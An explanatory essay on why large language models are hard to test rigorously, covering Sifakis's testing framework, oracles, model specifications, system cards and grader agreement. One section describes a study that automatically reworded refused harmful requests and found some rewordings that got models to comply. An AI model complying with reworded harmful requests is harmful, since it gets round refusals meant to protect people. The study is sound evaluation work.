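# Why Large Language Models Are Hard to Test Rigorously

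## What rigorous testing requires

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text prompt and returns a text response. Developers train it on a very large body of writing rather than programming its behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software. People test how well a model works by giving it prompts and counting how often its responses are acceptable. Many published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

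A benchmark score measures how a model performs on the questions in the benchmark, but users mostly care about how it will answer other questions. Engineers who test circuits or aircraft software also have to draw conclusions about cases they haven't tried, and they have developed methods for doing so. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, doubts that those methods carry over to language models. In *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that rigorous testing of such models "seems almost impossible". His reasons rest on a general account of testing that covers planets and vaccines as well as software.

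### The parts of a test

A system S takes an input x and returns an output y = S(x). A property P(x, y), also called a success criterion, is a condition that is true when y is an acceptable output for x. For a program that squares numbers, P is y = x². A specification states the property precisely enough that different people or programs would apply it in the same way.

Testing also requires two components around the system, a test-case generator and an oracle. The generator chooses the inputs, called test cases; for a language model, a test case is a prompt or a whole conversation. The oracle examines each input together with its output and returns a verdict of pass or fail. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of language models as aids in testing other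 software, counts expected outputs, checks written into the code, comparisons between programs, and human judgment as oracles. When a tester has no formal specification and no automatic check, a person has to read the output and decide whether it passes.

Oracles can also give wrong verdicts. Barr and colleagues compare a real oracle with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it passes is acceptable, and complete if it passes everything that is acceptable. Outside trivial cases, nobody has the ground truth to compare against, so testers need some other reason to trust an oracle's verdicts. Sifakis accepts a human expert as an oracle if the expert judges by "unambiguous and justifiable criteria", and much of his case against testing language models depends on that condition.

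A language model fits this notation as a function from a space of prompts to a space of responses, but its response often depends on random sampling inside the software (Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac, 2024, *TEL'M*). The model can therefore pass a test on one run and fail it on another with the same prompt.

### Why passing tests prove so little

The claim "S satisfies P" means that P holds on every run of every test case. A single failure refutes the claim, but passing tests can prove it only if they cover every input.

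Even a simple machine usually has too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. A person can check any single answer by hand, but there are 2^54 pairs of integers, and testing them all would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds per multiplication. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical multiplications that the circuit gets wrong. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

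His way out was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he described an engineer who studies the internal structure of a mechanism and becomes convinced that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. The knowledge of the structure carries the inference from the tried cases to the untried ones. Verification takes this to its end point: the engineer builds a mathematical model of the system and proves the property from the model, for every state that the model allows. (The proof is about the model, so it holds for the machine only as far as the model is faithful.)

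In white-box testing, testers use a model of the system's internals to choose test cases; in black-box testing, they use only inputs and outputs. Sifakis holds that only black-box testing is currently possible for neural networks. Anyone with a network's files can inspect its arithmetic, but networks are so large and nonlinear that researchers have not yet derived a usable account of their behaviour. In a later article, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) grants that researchers have proved restricted properties of networks, such as that specified small changes to one input do not alter the output. He denies that such results extend to the properties that make a whole system trustworthy.

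### Efficiency and score

A tester who can neither try every case nor reason from a model of the system has to choose test cases well. Random selection is inadequate for critical systems, where the tolerable failure rate may be as low as 10^-8 per hour. Sifakis therefore asks what makes a selection method good for any system.

He calls two test cases equivalent for P if they always receive the same verdict. A tester who knew which cases were equivalent could try just one from each group. But the tester runs the tests to find out the verdicts. In practice, an equivalence class is therefore a group of test cases that the tester *assumes* will pass or fail together, based on a belief about how the system works, and that belief also needs to be checked.

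The framework then has two functions. The efficiency function eff(T) takes a set of test cases T and returns a number between 0 and 1: the extent to which T exercises the features of the system that matter for P. In conventional software this is a measure of coverage, such as the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. A rule for computing it is a coverage criterion. The score function sc(T, R) takes the test set and the resulting runs R and returns a measure of how likely it is that the system has the property. Often it is just the success rate. Sifakis places three minimal requirements on the pair:

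- **Monotonicity.** If T1 is contained in T2, then eff(T1) ≤ eff(T2). Adding test cases never lowers efficiency.
- **Consistency.** If two test cases are equivalent for P, each is as efficient as the other when used alone.
- **Reproducibility.** If eff(T1) = eff(T2), then sc(T1, R1) and sc(T2, R2) are similar, within a margin that the theory behind the method should supply.

Consistency makes sense only under the working definition of equivalence. A faultless system passes every test case, so under the strict definition all cases are equivalent and none is more worth trying than another. Reproducibility is the most important requirement. It means that two teams who test equally thoroughly, with different test cases, should reach about the same result. If they do not, the score depends on which cases a team chose. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis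 and colleagues, 2024) keeps this requirement when it restates the framework, with "coverage" in place of "efficiency".

Test cases also differ in how much they should count. A case may deserve more weight because it comes up often in use or is good at exposing faults. Sifakis calls this weight "significance", but *test-case weight* is a safer name because "significance" means something else in statistics.

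### A worked example

Consider a controller for a car. It reads the distance d to the obstacle ahead, in whole metres from 0 to 100, and outputs a speed v in metres per second. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so from speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop. The property is that it can always stop in time:

P(d, v): v² ≤ 10d

The car stands still below 10 metres, drives at speed d/2 from 10 metres up to 40, and drives at 20 from 40 metres on. Algebra verifies this design for every distance, including fractions of a metre. The case of the standing car is trivial. In the middle range d²/4 ≤ 10d holds because d is at most 40, and in the top range 400 ≤ 10d holds because d is at least 40.

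Now suppose the programmer types 36 where the design has 40. A tester working from the design document uses the equivalence classes 0–9, 10–39 and 40–100. She defines eff(T) as the share of classes from which the test set T contains at least one case, and sc(T, R) as the share of the classes tried in which every case passed. Her test set is {5, 20, 80}. The controller outputs 0, 10 and 20, all safe, so her efficiency and score are both 1. A colleague picks {5, 37, 80}. His efficiency is also 1, but his score is 2/3, because at 37 metres the faulty controller outputs 20, which is unsafe since 400 is more than 370.

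So reproducibility has failed, which shows that 20 and 37 did not belong in the same class. The testers then read the code and split the range at the real threshold, which gives four classes, 0–9, 10–35, 36–39 and 40–100. Any test set that includes a case from all four now scores exactly 3/4, whoever picks the cases. Monotonicity holds, since adding a case cannot reduce the number of classes tested. Consistency also holds. For example, 20 and 30 are in the same class, and either alone gives an efficiency of 1/4. Below full efficiency, scores can still disagree. The sets {5, 20} and {5, 37} both have efficiency 1/2, but the first scores 1 and the second 1/2. Sifakis also asks that scores become more accurate as efficiency rises, and a real method would have to state the margin of error at each level of efficiency.

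Test-case weight matters when we want to know what the 3/4 means on the road. The faulty band, 36 to 39 metres, contains 4 of the 101 possible readings. If all readings are equally common, the controller outputs a safe speed about 96 per cent of the time. The same controller does so only 80 per cent of the time if the car spends a fifth of its time in traffic with gaps in that band.

The example is easy because P is an inequality between numbers, which a one-line program can check, and because the code contains a visible threshold where behaviour changes. Without the code, the testers would have had no particular reason to treat 36–39 as a separate class.

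### Six systems compared

Sifakis applies the framework to six systems, in order of increasing difficulty. ChatGPT stands in for language models generally.

| System | Property | Test method | Oracle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's theory, a mathematical model | Coverage based on the model | Measurements | Conclusive |
| Flight controller | Safety properties, with a mathematical model | Coverage based on the model | Automated analysis of runs | Conclusive |
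| Human population | Response to a treatment such as a vaccine | Clinical trials with statistical sampling | Experts analysing clinical data | Statistical |
| Image classifier | Which images show cats and which show dogs | Open question | People with unambiguous criteria | Perhaps statistical |
| Simulated self-driving system | Formal properties such as traffic rules | Open question | Automated analysis of runs | Perhaps statistical |
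| ChatGPT | Relation between questions and answers in natural language | Open question | People with subjective criteria | None that is objective |

Physicists and flight engineers have models they can use to identify the critical points to test, so a long run of passes at those points is meaningful evidence. That evidence is not conclusive for the solar system, since Mercury's orbit departs measurably from Newton's prediction.

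Vaccine trials are a more useful precedent for AI than flight controller tests. Those tests rely on a model, but nobody has a detailed model of how a whole population will respond to a vaccine. Vaccine trials rely on sampling instead. Statisticians know how to divide a population into groups and sample people from each in proportion to its share of the population, so other researchers can reproduce the results.

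An image classifier lacks such a method, although it does have a working oracle. People agree on which pictures show a cat, even though no one can write down a formula for "cat". The classifier is also prone to errors on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a human oracle sees no difference. Two cases that should be equivalent then receive different verdicts, as 20 and 37 did in the controller, but here nobody can point to the faulty line. Sifakis thinks that statistical criteria for the causes of such errors might allow testers to relax the requirement violated by adversarial examples.

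With self-driving systems, the property is easy to check, since a program can detect whether a simulated car broke a traffic rule. Choosing the driving scenarios is the hard part, though there has been some progress since 2023. Li and colleagues divided driving into three kinds of situation (open road, merging and crossing), calculated from each car's braking and acceleration which configurations were critical, and ran four open-source autopilots through them. They found accidents, software failures and traffic violations. One autopilot, Apollo, drove off from a standstill at a traffic light in every configuration tried, even though it could not clear the junction before the side road's light turned green.

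The method saves effort because testers assume that a car that handles the most critical case will also handle milder ones. This kind of equivalence assumption failed for the controller, and it is doubtful here too. Sifakis reports in the 2026 article that AI driving systems do not reliably succeed in easier scenarios after succeeding in harder ones. So although the method is far better than counting miles, it remains uncertain whether self-driving systems can be tested rigorously.

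ChatGPT is the only one of the six for which both the choice of test cases and the oracle are in doubt.

### The argument about language models

Sifakis makes his case against rigorous testing of language models in a few sentences. Set out in full, with the steps that his framework supplies, it runs as follows:

1. A rigorous test needs a property precise enough for an oracle to apply by unambiguous criteria.
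2. For prompts and responses in unrestricted natural language, nobody has characterised precisely which responses are correct for which prompts. No such property is therefore available.
3. Without a usable model of the system's behaviour, results on the cases tried extend to other cases only through a sampling method, which needs coverage criteria and test-case weights.
4. Natural language has no accepted coverage criteria or test-case weights, and finding them seems difficult, if not impossible.
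5. A benchmark is a finite set of test cases, and its authors had to choose it without the property that (1) demands and the criteria that (3) demands.
6. Therefore success on benchmarks does not soundly support the claim that a language model has the property in question, such as understanding language, on prompts outside the benchmark.

Testers lack both a well-defined property to test for and a sound method of sampling prompts, and either problem alone would make language models hard to test rigorously. Even with a perfect judge of responses, testers would know only how the model did on the prompts they tried, and would have no reason to extend the result to the rest. A perfect sampling scheme would not help much either if two competent graders disagreed about what counts as a pass.

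The conclusion is about what can be inferred from tests. Language models may still be very good, and benchmarks are still useful for finding failures, since one clear failure refutes a universal claim however the tester found it. Sifakis also makes an exception for language restricted to a subset with rigorous semantics, where he allows that the property can be specified.

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, define coverage as the percentage of necessary test cases that a test set contains, but for prompts nobody knows how many cases are necessary. They attribute the problem to the size of the models, which forces testers to work from outside, to the randomness of the responses, and to the lack of any natural ordering of texts. With the controller, a tester who finds a failure at 37 metres can try 36 and 35 to locate the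 edge of the faulty region, but no prompt is the obvious next one to try after "Summarise this contract". *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which concerns AI systems more broadly, also lists the oracle problem, the size of the problem domain and the lack of reliable criteria for when to stop testing among the limits that traditional methods meet in machine learning.

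The argument also depends on two ideas that are easy to confuse because both are called significance. Test-case weight reflects how often a kind of prompt occurs in use or how likely it is to expose a fault. A result is statistically significant if sampling luck alone would be unlikely to produce it. Cybenko and colleagues separate the two by first choosing a probability distribution over prompts, based on the intended use, and then asking how many prompts to draw from it for a given level of confidence.

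More testing reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. Suppose engineers drive the faulty car on an empty motorway and log a million readings, all above 40 metres. Every reading passes, and luck cannot plausibly explain the result, but the tests miss the fault between 36 and 39 metres. Sifakis makes the same complaint about a self-driving system said to be safe after ten billion simulated miles, because the figure means little until somebody relates simulated miles to real ones and weights each kind of road, traffic and weather appropriately. A tester can also make the opposite mistake, by trying only five prompts despite knowing exactly how often each kind occurs. A claim about use based on a benchmark score needs both weights that match the use and a sample large enough to rule out luck.

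The 2026 article restates the argument in a discussion of autonomous machines. It classes language models as "non-technical" systems, whose outputs people have to interpret, and argues that benchmarks chosen by experts cannot show that testing covers the much larger space of possible queries. Sifakis slightly softens his position on the oracle, accepting that an answer to a factual question, such as the capital of a country, can be checked objectively against an external source. He still considers judgments about what a response means and whether it is appropriate in its context to be subjective.

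## Why correct responses resist formal specification

Sifakis calls language models non-technical because people have to interpret their outputs. A technical system's inputs and outputs belong to mathematical domains, so a predicate over those domains can determine whether an output is correct. The car controller is technical because it takes a distance as input and outputs a speed. Sifakis also counts some AI systems as technical, including chess programs and controllers that read physical quantities and issue numerical commands.

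A program can check the predicate "is less than 24 degrees" by comparing two numbers. To check "is the capital of", it has to connect two names with a city and a country, which requires knowledge about the world that neither name contains.

Checking a model's answer against a stored list of capitals is as mechanical as comparing a temperature reading with an expected number. Both tests also require interpretation. Engineers testing a temperature sensor choose the Celsius scale and the sensor's position once, before the tests begin, and those decisions hold for every reading. With a language model, the tester has to interpret each prompt separately. Someone who asks for the capital of Bolivia may want Sucre, which the constitution names as the capital, or La Paz, where the government sits. A list can hold both, but the tester still has to work out which one the person wanted.

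Bias, fairness and appropriateness are harder still, in Sifakis's view, because the verdict can depend on the evaluator's own values. Saba, in *Let's Be Objective about Large Language Models*, instead distinguishes tasks by their output. If a model turns an English question into a database query, a tester can check objectively whether the query is right. If it turns English into more English, as in a summary, Saba considers the evaluation entirely subjective. That goes too far, because some of what makes a summary correct is objective. For example, a summary that moves an appointment from May to June is wrong whoever reads it.

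### Summarising a letter for a worried relative

Suppose a hospital writes to tell a man that his scan shows a small nodule in one lung and that most nodules of this size are harmless. It asks him to come back for a second scan in March and gives a number to ring if he starts coughing up blood. His daughter pastes the letter into a chatbot and types, "Summarise this for Mum, she's worried." Here x is the request together with the letter, and y is the chatbot's response. The tester wants a property P(x, y) that is true of good summaries and false of bad ones.

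The simplest attempt compares the response with a reference summary r(x) that an expert has written:

P₁(x, y): y = r(x)

A program can instantly check whether a summary matches a reference word for word, but this rule rejects nearly every good summary. "He has a second scan in March" and "The hospital wants to scan him again in March" are equally good, but at most one can match the reference. If the tester instead requires only a large overlap in words, "the nodule is not harmless" scores almost as well as "the nodule is harmless", which means the opposite.

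A better rule looks at content:

P₂(x, y): the letter supports every statement in y, and y has at most 100 words

Now many wordings pass, but so does "The hospital has written about a scan", which would leave Mum more worried. The word "supports" also needs interpreting. If most nodules of this size are harmless, it is unclear whether the letter supports "it's probably nothing".

The tester can add a checklist:

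P₃(x, y): P₂(x, y), and y mentions the nodule, the good odds, the second scan and the phone number

A checklist works quite well for this one letter, but only because the tester read the letter and picked out the points that matter. The next letter may be about a mortgage, and a checklist for letters in general would have to include something like "whatever the reader needs to know". What Mum needs to know depends on facts outside the prompt, such as whether she has heard about the scan. The request is also ambiguous, since "for Mum" could mean a message addressed to her or notes for the daughter to use on the phone. A model might reasonably respond with a clarifying question, and the tester would then need a rule for when that is acceptable.

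Finally, the tester tries to capture the tone:

P₄(x, y): P₃(x, y), and y is honest without causing needless alarm

Two graders who know the family well can still disagree about whether to mention the coughing to Mum. One would leave it out because Mum is already frightened and the daughter can watch for it. The other thinks it reckless to hide a warning sign from the person who lives with the patient. Both understand the letter, and more information about the family may not resolve their disagreement.

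Attempts at formal specification are still useful. A program can check whether a summary stays within the word limit and whether its phone number matches the one in the letter. A summary with the wrong number fails regardless of its tone. Barr and colleagues would call a set of necessary conditions like these a complete but not sound oracle, because it passes every good summary and also some bad ones.

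### Three meanings of "unspecifiable"

In the 2023 paper, Sifakis writes that the property of a language model "cannot be specified unambiguously" unless the language is restricted. That could mean any of three things:

- **No correct relation exists.** For some prompts there is no fact about which responses are acceptable.
- **A correct relation exists, but no program can decide it.** Every response is acceptable or not, yet no program can tell which.
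- **People disagree about the relation.** Each evaluator may have a clear standard, but the standards differ.

The prompt in the Bolivian question doesn't settle whether "La Paz" is right, partly because P(x, y) leaves out c, the circumstances of the person asking. P(x, c, y) can have a definite value where P(x, y) has none, so the example gives less support than it seems to for the claim that no correct relation exists. Testers can therefore write down who is asking and why before they grade. But the model sees only x, so they also have to decide what response would seem sensible to someone who doesn't know c.

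Sifakis himself grants that P "admits a finite, albeit very complex, representation", namely a table that pairs questions with answers, because a conversation of limited length allows only finitely many of each. He uses this table to argue against the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, since a machine that simply stored the table would pass. But a program can decide any finite relation by looking up the entry, so the claim that no program can decide P is mathematically false for prompts and responses of bounded length.

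In practice, nobody could build the table of correct responses. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 100^1000 = 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A much shorter program might compute the same relation, just as the formula y = x² replaces an endless table of squares. Nobody has found such a program for ordinary language or shown that none exists. Human readers give some reason to think one does, since they can judge summaries they have never seen before without storing a table.

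Somebody also has to fill in the table. In the Turing test, Sifakis takes P to be the criteria that the experimenter applies, so a different experimenter could produce a different table. A more accurate notation is P_g(x, y), the verdict of a grader g. Pairs of prompts and responses then fall into three regions: those that every competent grader accepts, those that every competent grader rejects, and those in dispute. Every competent grader would reject a summary of the hospital letter that gives the wrong month, but they would disagree about one that omits the coughing.

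When people disagree about which responses are correct, a test score depends on the choice of grader only to the extent that the test produces responses they disagree about. Researchers can measure how often this happens, so the disagreement doesn't make all testing subjective. Sifakis's premise that nobody has precisely characterised the correct responses still holds, because it concerns what people have managed to write down, but it doesn't follow that nobody ever could.

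### Weyuker's non-testable programs

Software testers faced a related difficulty long before language models. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right output is too hard in practice. People write many such programs because they don't know the answer. A program that computes the ten-billionth digit of pi has exactly one correct output, but testers who could easily check that digit would have little need for the program. Other programs produce more output than anyone can read. Weyuker also described testers who misunderstand the task and so check the output against a specification that differs from the original.

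In most of these cases, a correct answer exists but takes a lot of work to find. The summary of the hospital letter, by contrast, takes half a minute to read, but it is hard to agree on the standard for judging it. Weyuker's misinformed tester is the closest match, although that tester has an original specification to go back to.

The difference affects which of her remedies still work. One was the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently by other programmers from the same specification. If the two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong. That inference fails for summaries of the hospital letter, because two good summaries will almost certainly differ. She also observed that testers can often recognise a wrong output even when they can't say what the right one is, and this carries over better.

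### Behaviour documents as specifications

Companies that build language models have tried to write down the missing specification. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out rules, defaults and worked examples for its models' behaviour. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Companies use such documents to train models as well as to evaluate them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets a standard for good rules that comes close to the definition of a specification. One person should be able to read a rule and answer a realistic prompt in a way that another person recognises as "clearly inside or outside the lines", apart from judgment calls at the margins. To settle conflicts, OpenAI gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. A user can't override the hard safety rule against helping to make a bomb, but can override a lower-level default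 against abuse by asking for a comic insult.

The Model Spec has guidance that applies to Mum's summary. OpenAI notes that its rule against lying can conflict with its rule about warmth, and resolves the conflict by allowing politeness but not white lies that would work against the user's interest. That rules out "there's nothing to worry about" but doesn't settle whether the summary should mention the coughing.

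OpenAI doesn't claim to have a complete decision procedure. It accepts that many questions have no single answer that everyone considers morally correct, and it doesn't expect explicit rules ever to capture everything that matters. It also points out that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, which is the problem of the missing c. OpenAI thus concedes a good deal to Sifakis. In effect, it replies that people can still use an incomplete public standard to argue about particular behaviour and check it.

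*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI researchers built from the company's Model Spec, with 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. In one, the developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, whatever happens, and the user then asks for three. A model judge reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the response, and scores compliance from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores and count 6 or 7 as a pass. Pass rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 72 per cent (GPT-4o) to 89 per cent (GPT-5 Thinking).

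Each conversation also has a short rubric that defines compliance for the judge. For the haiku, only a single poem complies. Guo and Wolfe write that "theoretically, the spec is sufficient" without these rubrics, but that adding them made the grading more accurate. Like the checklist in P₃, each rubric makes the property precise only for its own prompt. Guo and Wolfe also warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations aren't weighted by importance or by frequency in real use.

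Anthropic moved further from rules with the constitution it released in January 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to show good judgment in new situations. The company kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that some specialised models don't fully fit the document.

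Explaining the reasons behind a principle may well help a model act sensibly in a case nobody foresaw, but it makes testing harder because two graders have more room to reach different verdicts. Commentary in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* gives an example. Claude is supposed to be loyal to Anthropic and also to support an information environment that people can trust. The commentators ask how that loyalty will affect Claude's answers when a user wants to compare it with competing products, and they find no answer in the constitution.

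### Stress-testing the Model Spec

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched systematically for cases that model specifications handle badly. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs from this list and had three language models write requests that bring the two values in a pair into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Variants in which the user already leans towards one value brought the total to more than 410,000 requests, from which the researchers selected a varied subset of about 300,000.

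Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). If r_i^v is the score of model i for value v, the disagreement on a request x is the larger of two standard deviations:

D(x) = max over v of SD(r_1^v, ..., r_12^v)

The researchers treated a D of 1.5 or more as high. D reaches 1.5 if, for example, half of the models score 6 on a value and the other half score 3. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

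The researchers then checked whether disagreement goes together with faults in the Model Spec. Three models from different companies read the whole document and voted on whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. Counting answers that the judges found ambiguous as failures, all five models failed on 1.1 per cent of 1,000 requests drawn at random from the pool and on 5.1 per cent of 1,000 requests that had divided the OpenAI models. Among the divided requests, the rate rose from 0.7 per cent where disagreement was lowest to 9.7 per cent where it was highest.

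The idea behind the comparison is that if five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps every possible answer does. Write A(x) for the set of responses that the document allows for prompt x. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues examined, A(x) goes wrong in several ways:

- **It can be empty.** Some requests are risky but might come from a legitimate researcher. Helping breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.
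- **Its boundary can be unclear.** A parent asks for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed a response that left them out, because it contained nothing false. Another failed it, because the omission itself misleads.
- **It can be too large.** A user in danger asks how to build a weapon for self-defence. A bare refusal complies, and so does a refusal that goes on to suggest safer ways to stay protected, although the second is far more helpful.

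The unclear boundaries are also visible in the judges' votes. All three judges had the same document, but their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

These percentages don't measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use, since the researchers built every request to force a conflict. The models' behaviour is also indirect evidence about the document. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) that models may disagree because of their training or abilities, even where the rules are clear. Models may also all resolve a real contradiction in the same way, in which case their answers won't differ.

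Xie and colleagues therefore examined the August 2026 version of the text itself. They considered translating it into a formal language but decided against it, because formal languages tend to lose exceptions, defaults and the differences between "may", "should" and "must". Instead they split the document into 405 rules in plain English, each with a condition and a required behaviour. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if some situation x meets both conditions and no response can satisfy both requirements, which means that A(x) is empty.

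A language model searched groups of related rules for conflicts. For each conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation and explain why nothing else in the document resolved it. Two human reviewers confirmed five of the 13 conflicts it reported. In one of the five, a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. One rule requires the model to give the translation without comment, and another requires it to point out the false premise.

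Some of the confirmed cases of inconsistent rules are weaker than others. In one, a user describes putting her child at risk and then asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mother. One rule allows the model to be polite, to avoid feeding worries about self-image, and another forbids flattery. A model that declines to flatter her breaks neither rule, because the first permits politeness but doesn't require it. So the pair looks consistent by the researchers' own definition.

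Four or five conflicts is a small number for 405 rules. When the researchers dropped the demand for a full explanation, the same model flagged 221 conflicts, but reviewers confirmed only three. They rejected most of the others because an exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the apparent conflict. The audit suggests that outright contradiction is a minor problem for the Model Spec compared with unclear boundaries, though Xie and colleagues looked only for contradictions and can't have found them all.

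### Testing the claims in system cards

System cards are another possible source of specifications. Developers publish them with new models to report how the models behaved in safety evaluations and what users can expect. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, asked how many of the claims in these documents an outsider can test. Their method, LEST, starts from the written claims and looks for prompts relevant to them.

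They applied it to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in three areas: mental health and self-harm, violent and harmful content, and fairness. Software extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers agreed that 56 of them were claims about the model. Only 29 of the 56 could be tested by prompting (20 of the 31 claims about Claude and 9 of the 25 about GPT-5.5). Eighteen of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat. Six described one component in isolation, such as a safety filter. For the remaining three, the researchers couldn't think of a prompt whose answer would objectively confirm or contradict the claim.

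Together, 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, exercised 17 of the 29 testable claims. The other 12 went untested, even though the benchmark covers the same broad subjects. A very good score on SORRY-Bench could therefore provide no evidence about those 12.

Refusal also isn't always the right criterion. One of the claims is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a harmful response would be consistent with it. The researchers judged that a model complying where it should refuse would contradict 11 claims, and the benchmark tested nine of these.

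Both models refused more than 95 per cent of the original prompts. The researchers then used software to generate 1,836 reworded versions, which were meant to keep the harmful request, and sent them to both models. Three automated classifiers labelled the responses by majority vote and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but seemed to comply with a reworded one.

Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312, or 6.1 per cent. In 159 cases the rewording had removed the request's original harmful intent, and in another 65 the reviewers found the intent unclear or couldn't agree on it. The intent had clearly survived in the other 88. The reviewers also checked the responses in these 88 cases and in the 47 with unclear intent, and mostly found that the model hadn't really complied.

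In a separate sample of 150 rewordings, the reviewers found that 89 per cent kept the harmful intent, compared with 28 per cent of those behind the flagged cases. The test assumes that each original prompt and its rewordings form an equivalence class. When a rewording accidentally makes a harmful request harmless, the model ought to answer it, but the classifiers then record a failure. Looking only at apparent failures therefore selects for rewordings that aren't equivalent to the original, which would explain the gap.

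The 19 confirmed failures still matter because they contradicted six of the nine claims. They came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and original prompt that the researchers could compare. There could be more failures, since people reviewed only the cases that the classifiers had flagged. For the other three claims, Moshood and colleagues report only that they observed no counterexample.

Deciding whether a response contradicts a claim can require interpretation. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a question-answering test for bias in which the model sometimes declined to answer although it had enough information. According to the card, this makes the model less informative "but does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues read those words as a general claim about the model and counted a response that listed ethnic slurs as a counterexample. Anthropic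 could reply that the sentence was only about the bias test. The three researchers agreed closely on which statements were claims (0.91 on the same kind of chance-corrected scale), but much less on whether complying with a harmful request would count as evidence against a given claim (0.46).

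## Human graders and model judges as substitutes for a specification

Testers who can't write down the property they want to test can still collect verdicts on individual responses. They can compare each response with a stored answer, or have an expert, a group of raters or another language model judge it. The tested model's score depends partly on which method they choose.

Testers build these oracles in five main ways and often combine them. In OpenAI's test of its Model Spec, for example, a model judge applied a rubric.

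| Oracle | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The response and a stored answer | Match or no match | A wrong stored answer; a matching rule that rejects good answers in other words |
| Expert grading | The prompt, the response and any source material | Pass or fail, or a score | Misreading, gaps in knowledge, differing standards |
| Rubric | The response and criteria written for that prompt | A verdict on each criterion, usually added up | Missing criteria, vague wording, arbitrary weights |
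| Pairwise preference | Two responses to the same prompt | The better one, or a tie | Undue influence of order or length |
| Model judge | Any of the above, written out as a prompt | Any of the above | The judge's own biases; different verdicts on repeated runs |

Graders often find it easier to compare two responses than to judge one alone, but a comparison doesn't determine P(x, y) for either of them. A model could win every comparison against a weaker model even if all its responses were unacceptable.

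### Errors in answer keys

A reference answer comes closest to a specification, because a program can apply it and everyone who runs the program gets the same verdict. But the reference answer can be wrong. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49 per cent of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong reference answer, two correct options or an unclear question. They found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked.

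If all of those errors were wrong answers in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5 per cent, and another model could beat it only by reproducing mistakes in the key. A gap of a point or two between models near the top of such a benchmark means little until somebody corrects the key. A virologist can at least correct a wrong answer in the key, because there is a right answer to look up.

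### How often experts agree

With open-ended responses, testers usually check a grader against a second grader. Raw agreement can be high for an uninteresting reason. Two graders who each pass 95 per cent of responses at random, without reading them, will agree about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

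κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the two graders who don't read anything get 0.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much researchers agree about which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a very open-ended question. The ten researchers who took part had between six months and four years of experience in the field. A language model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

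The researchers agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards, while chance alone would produce 50 per cent. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68 per cent, only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and then reported strong confidence, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons. It reached 83 per cent when the confident researcher's scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points, but very few pairs met that condition.

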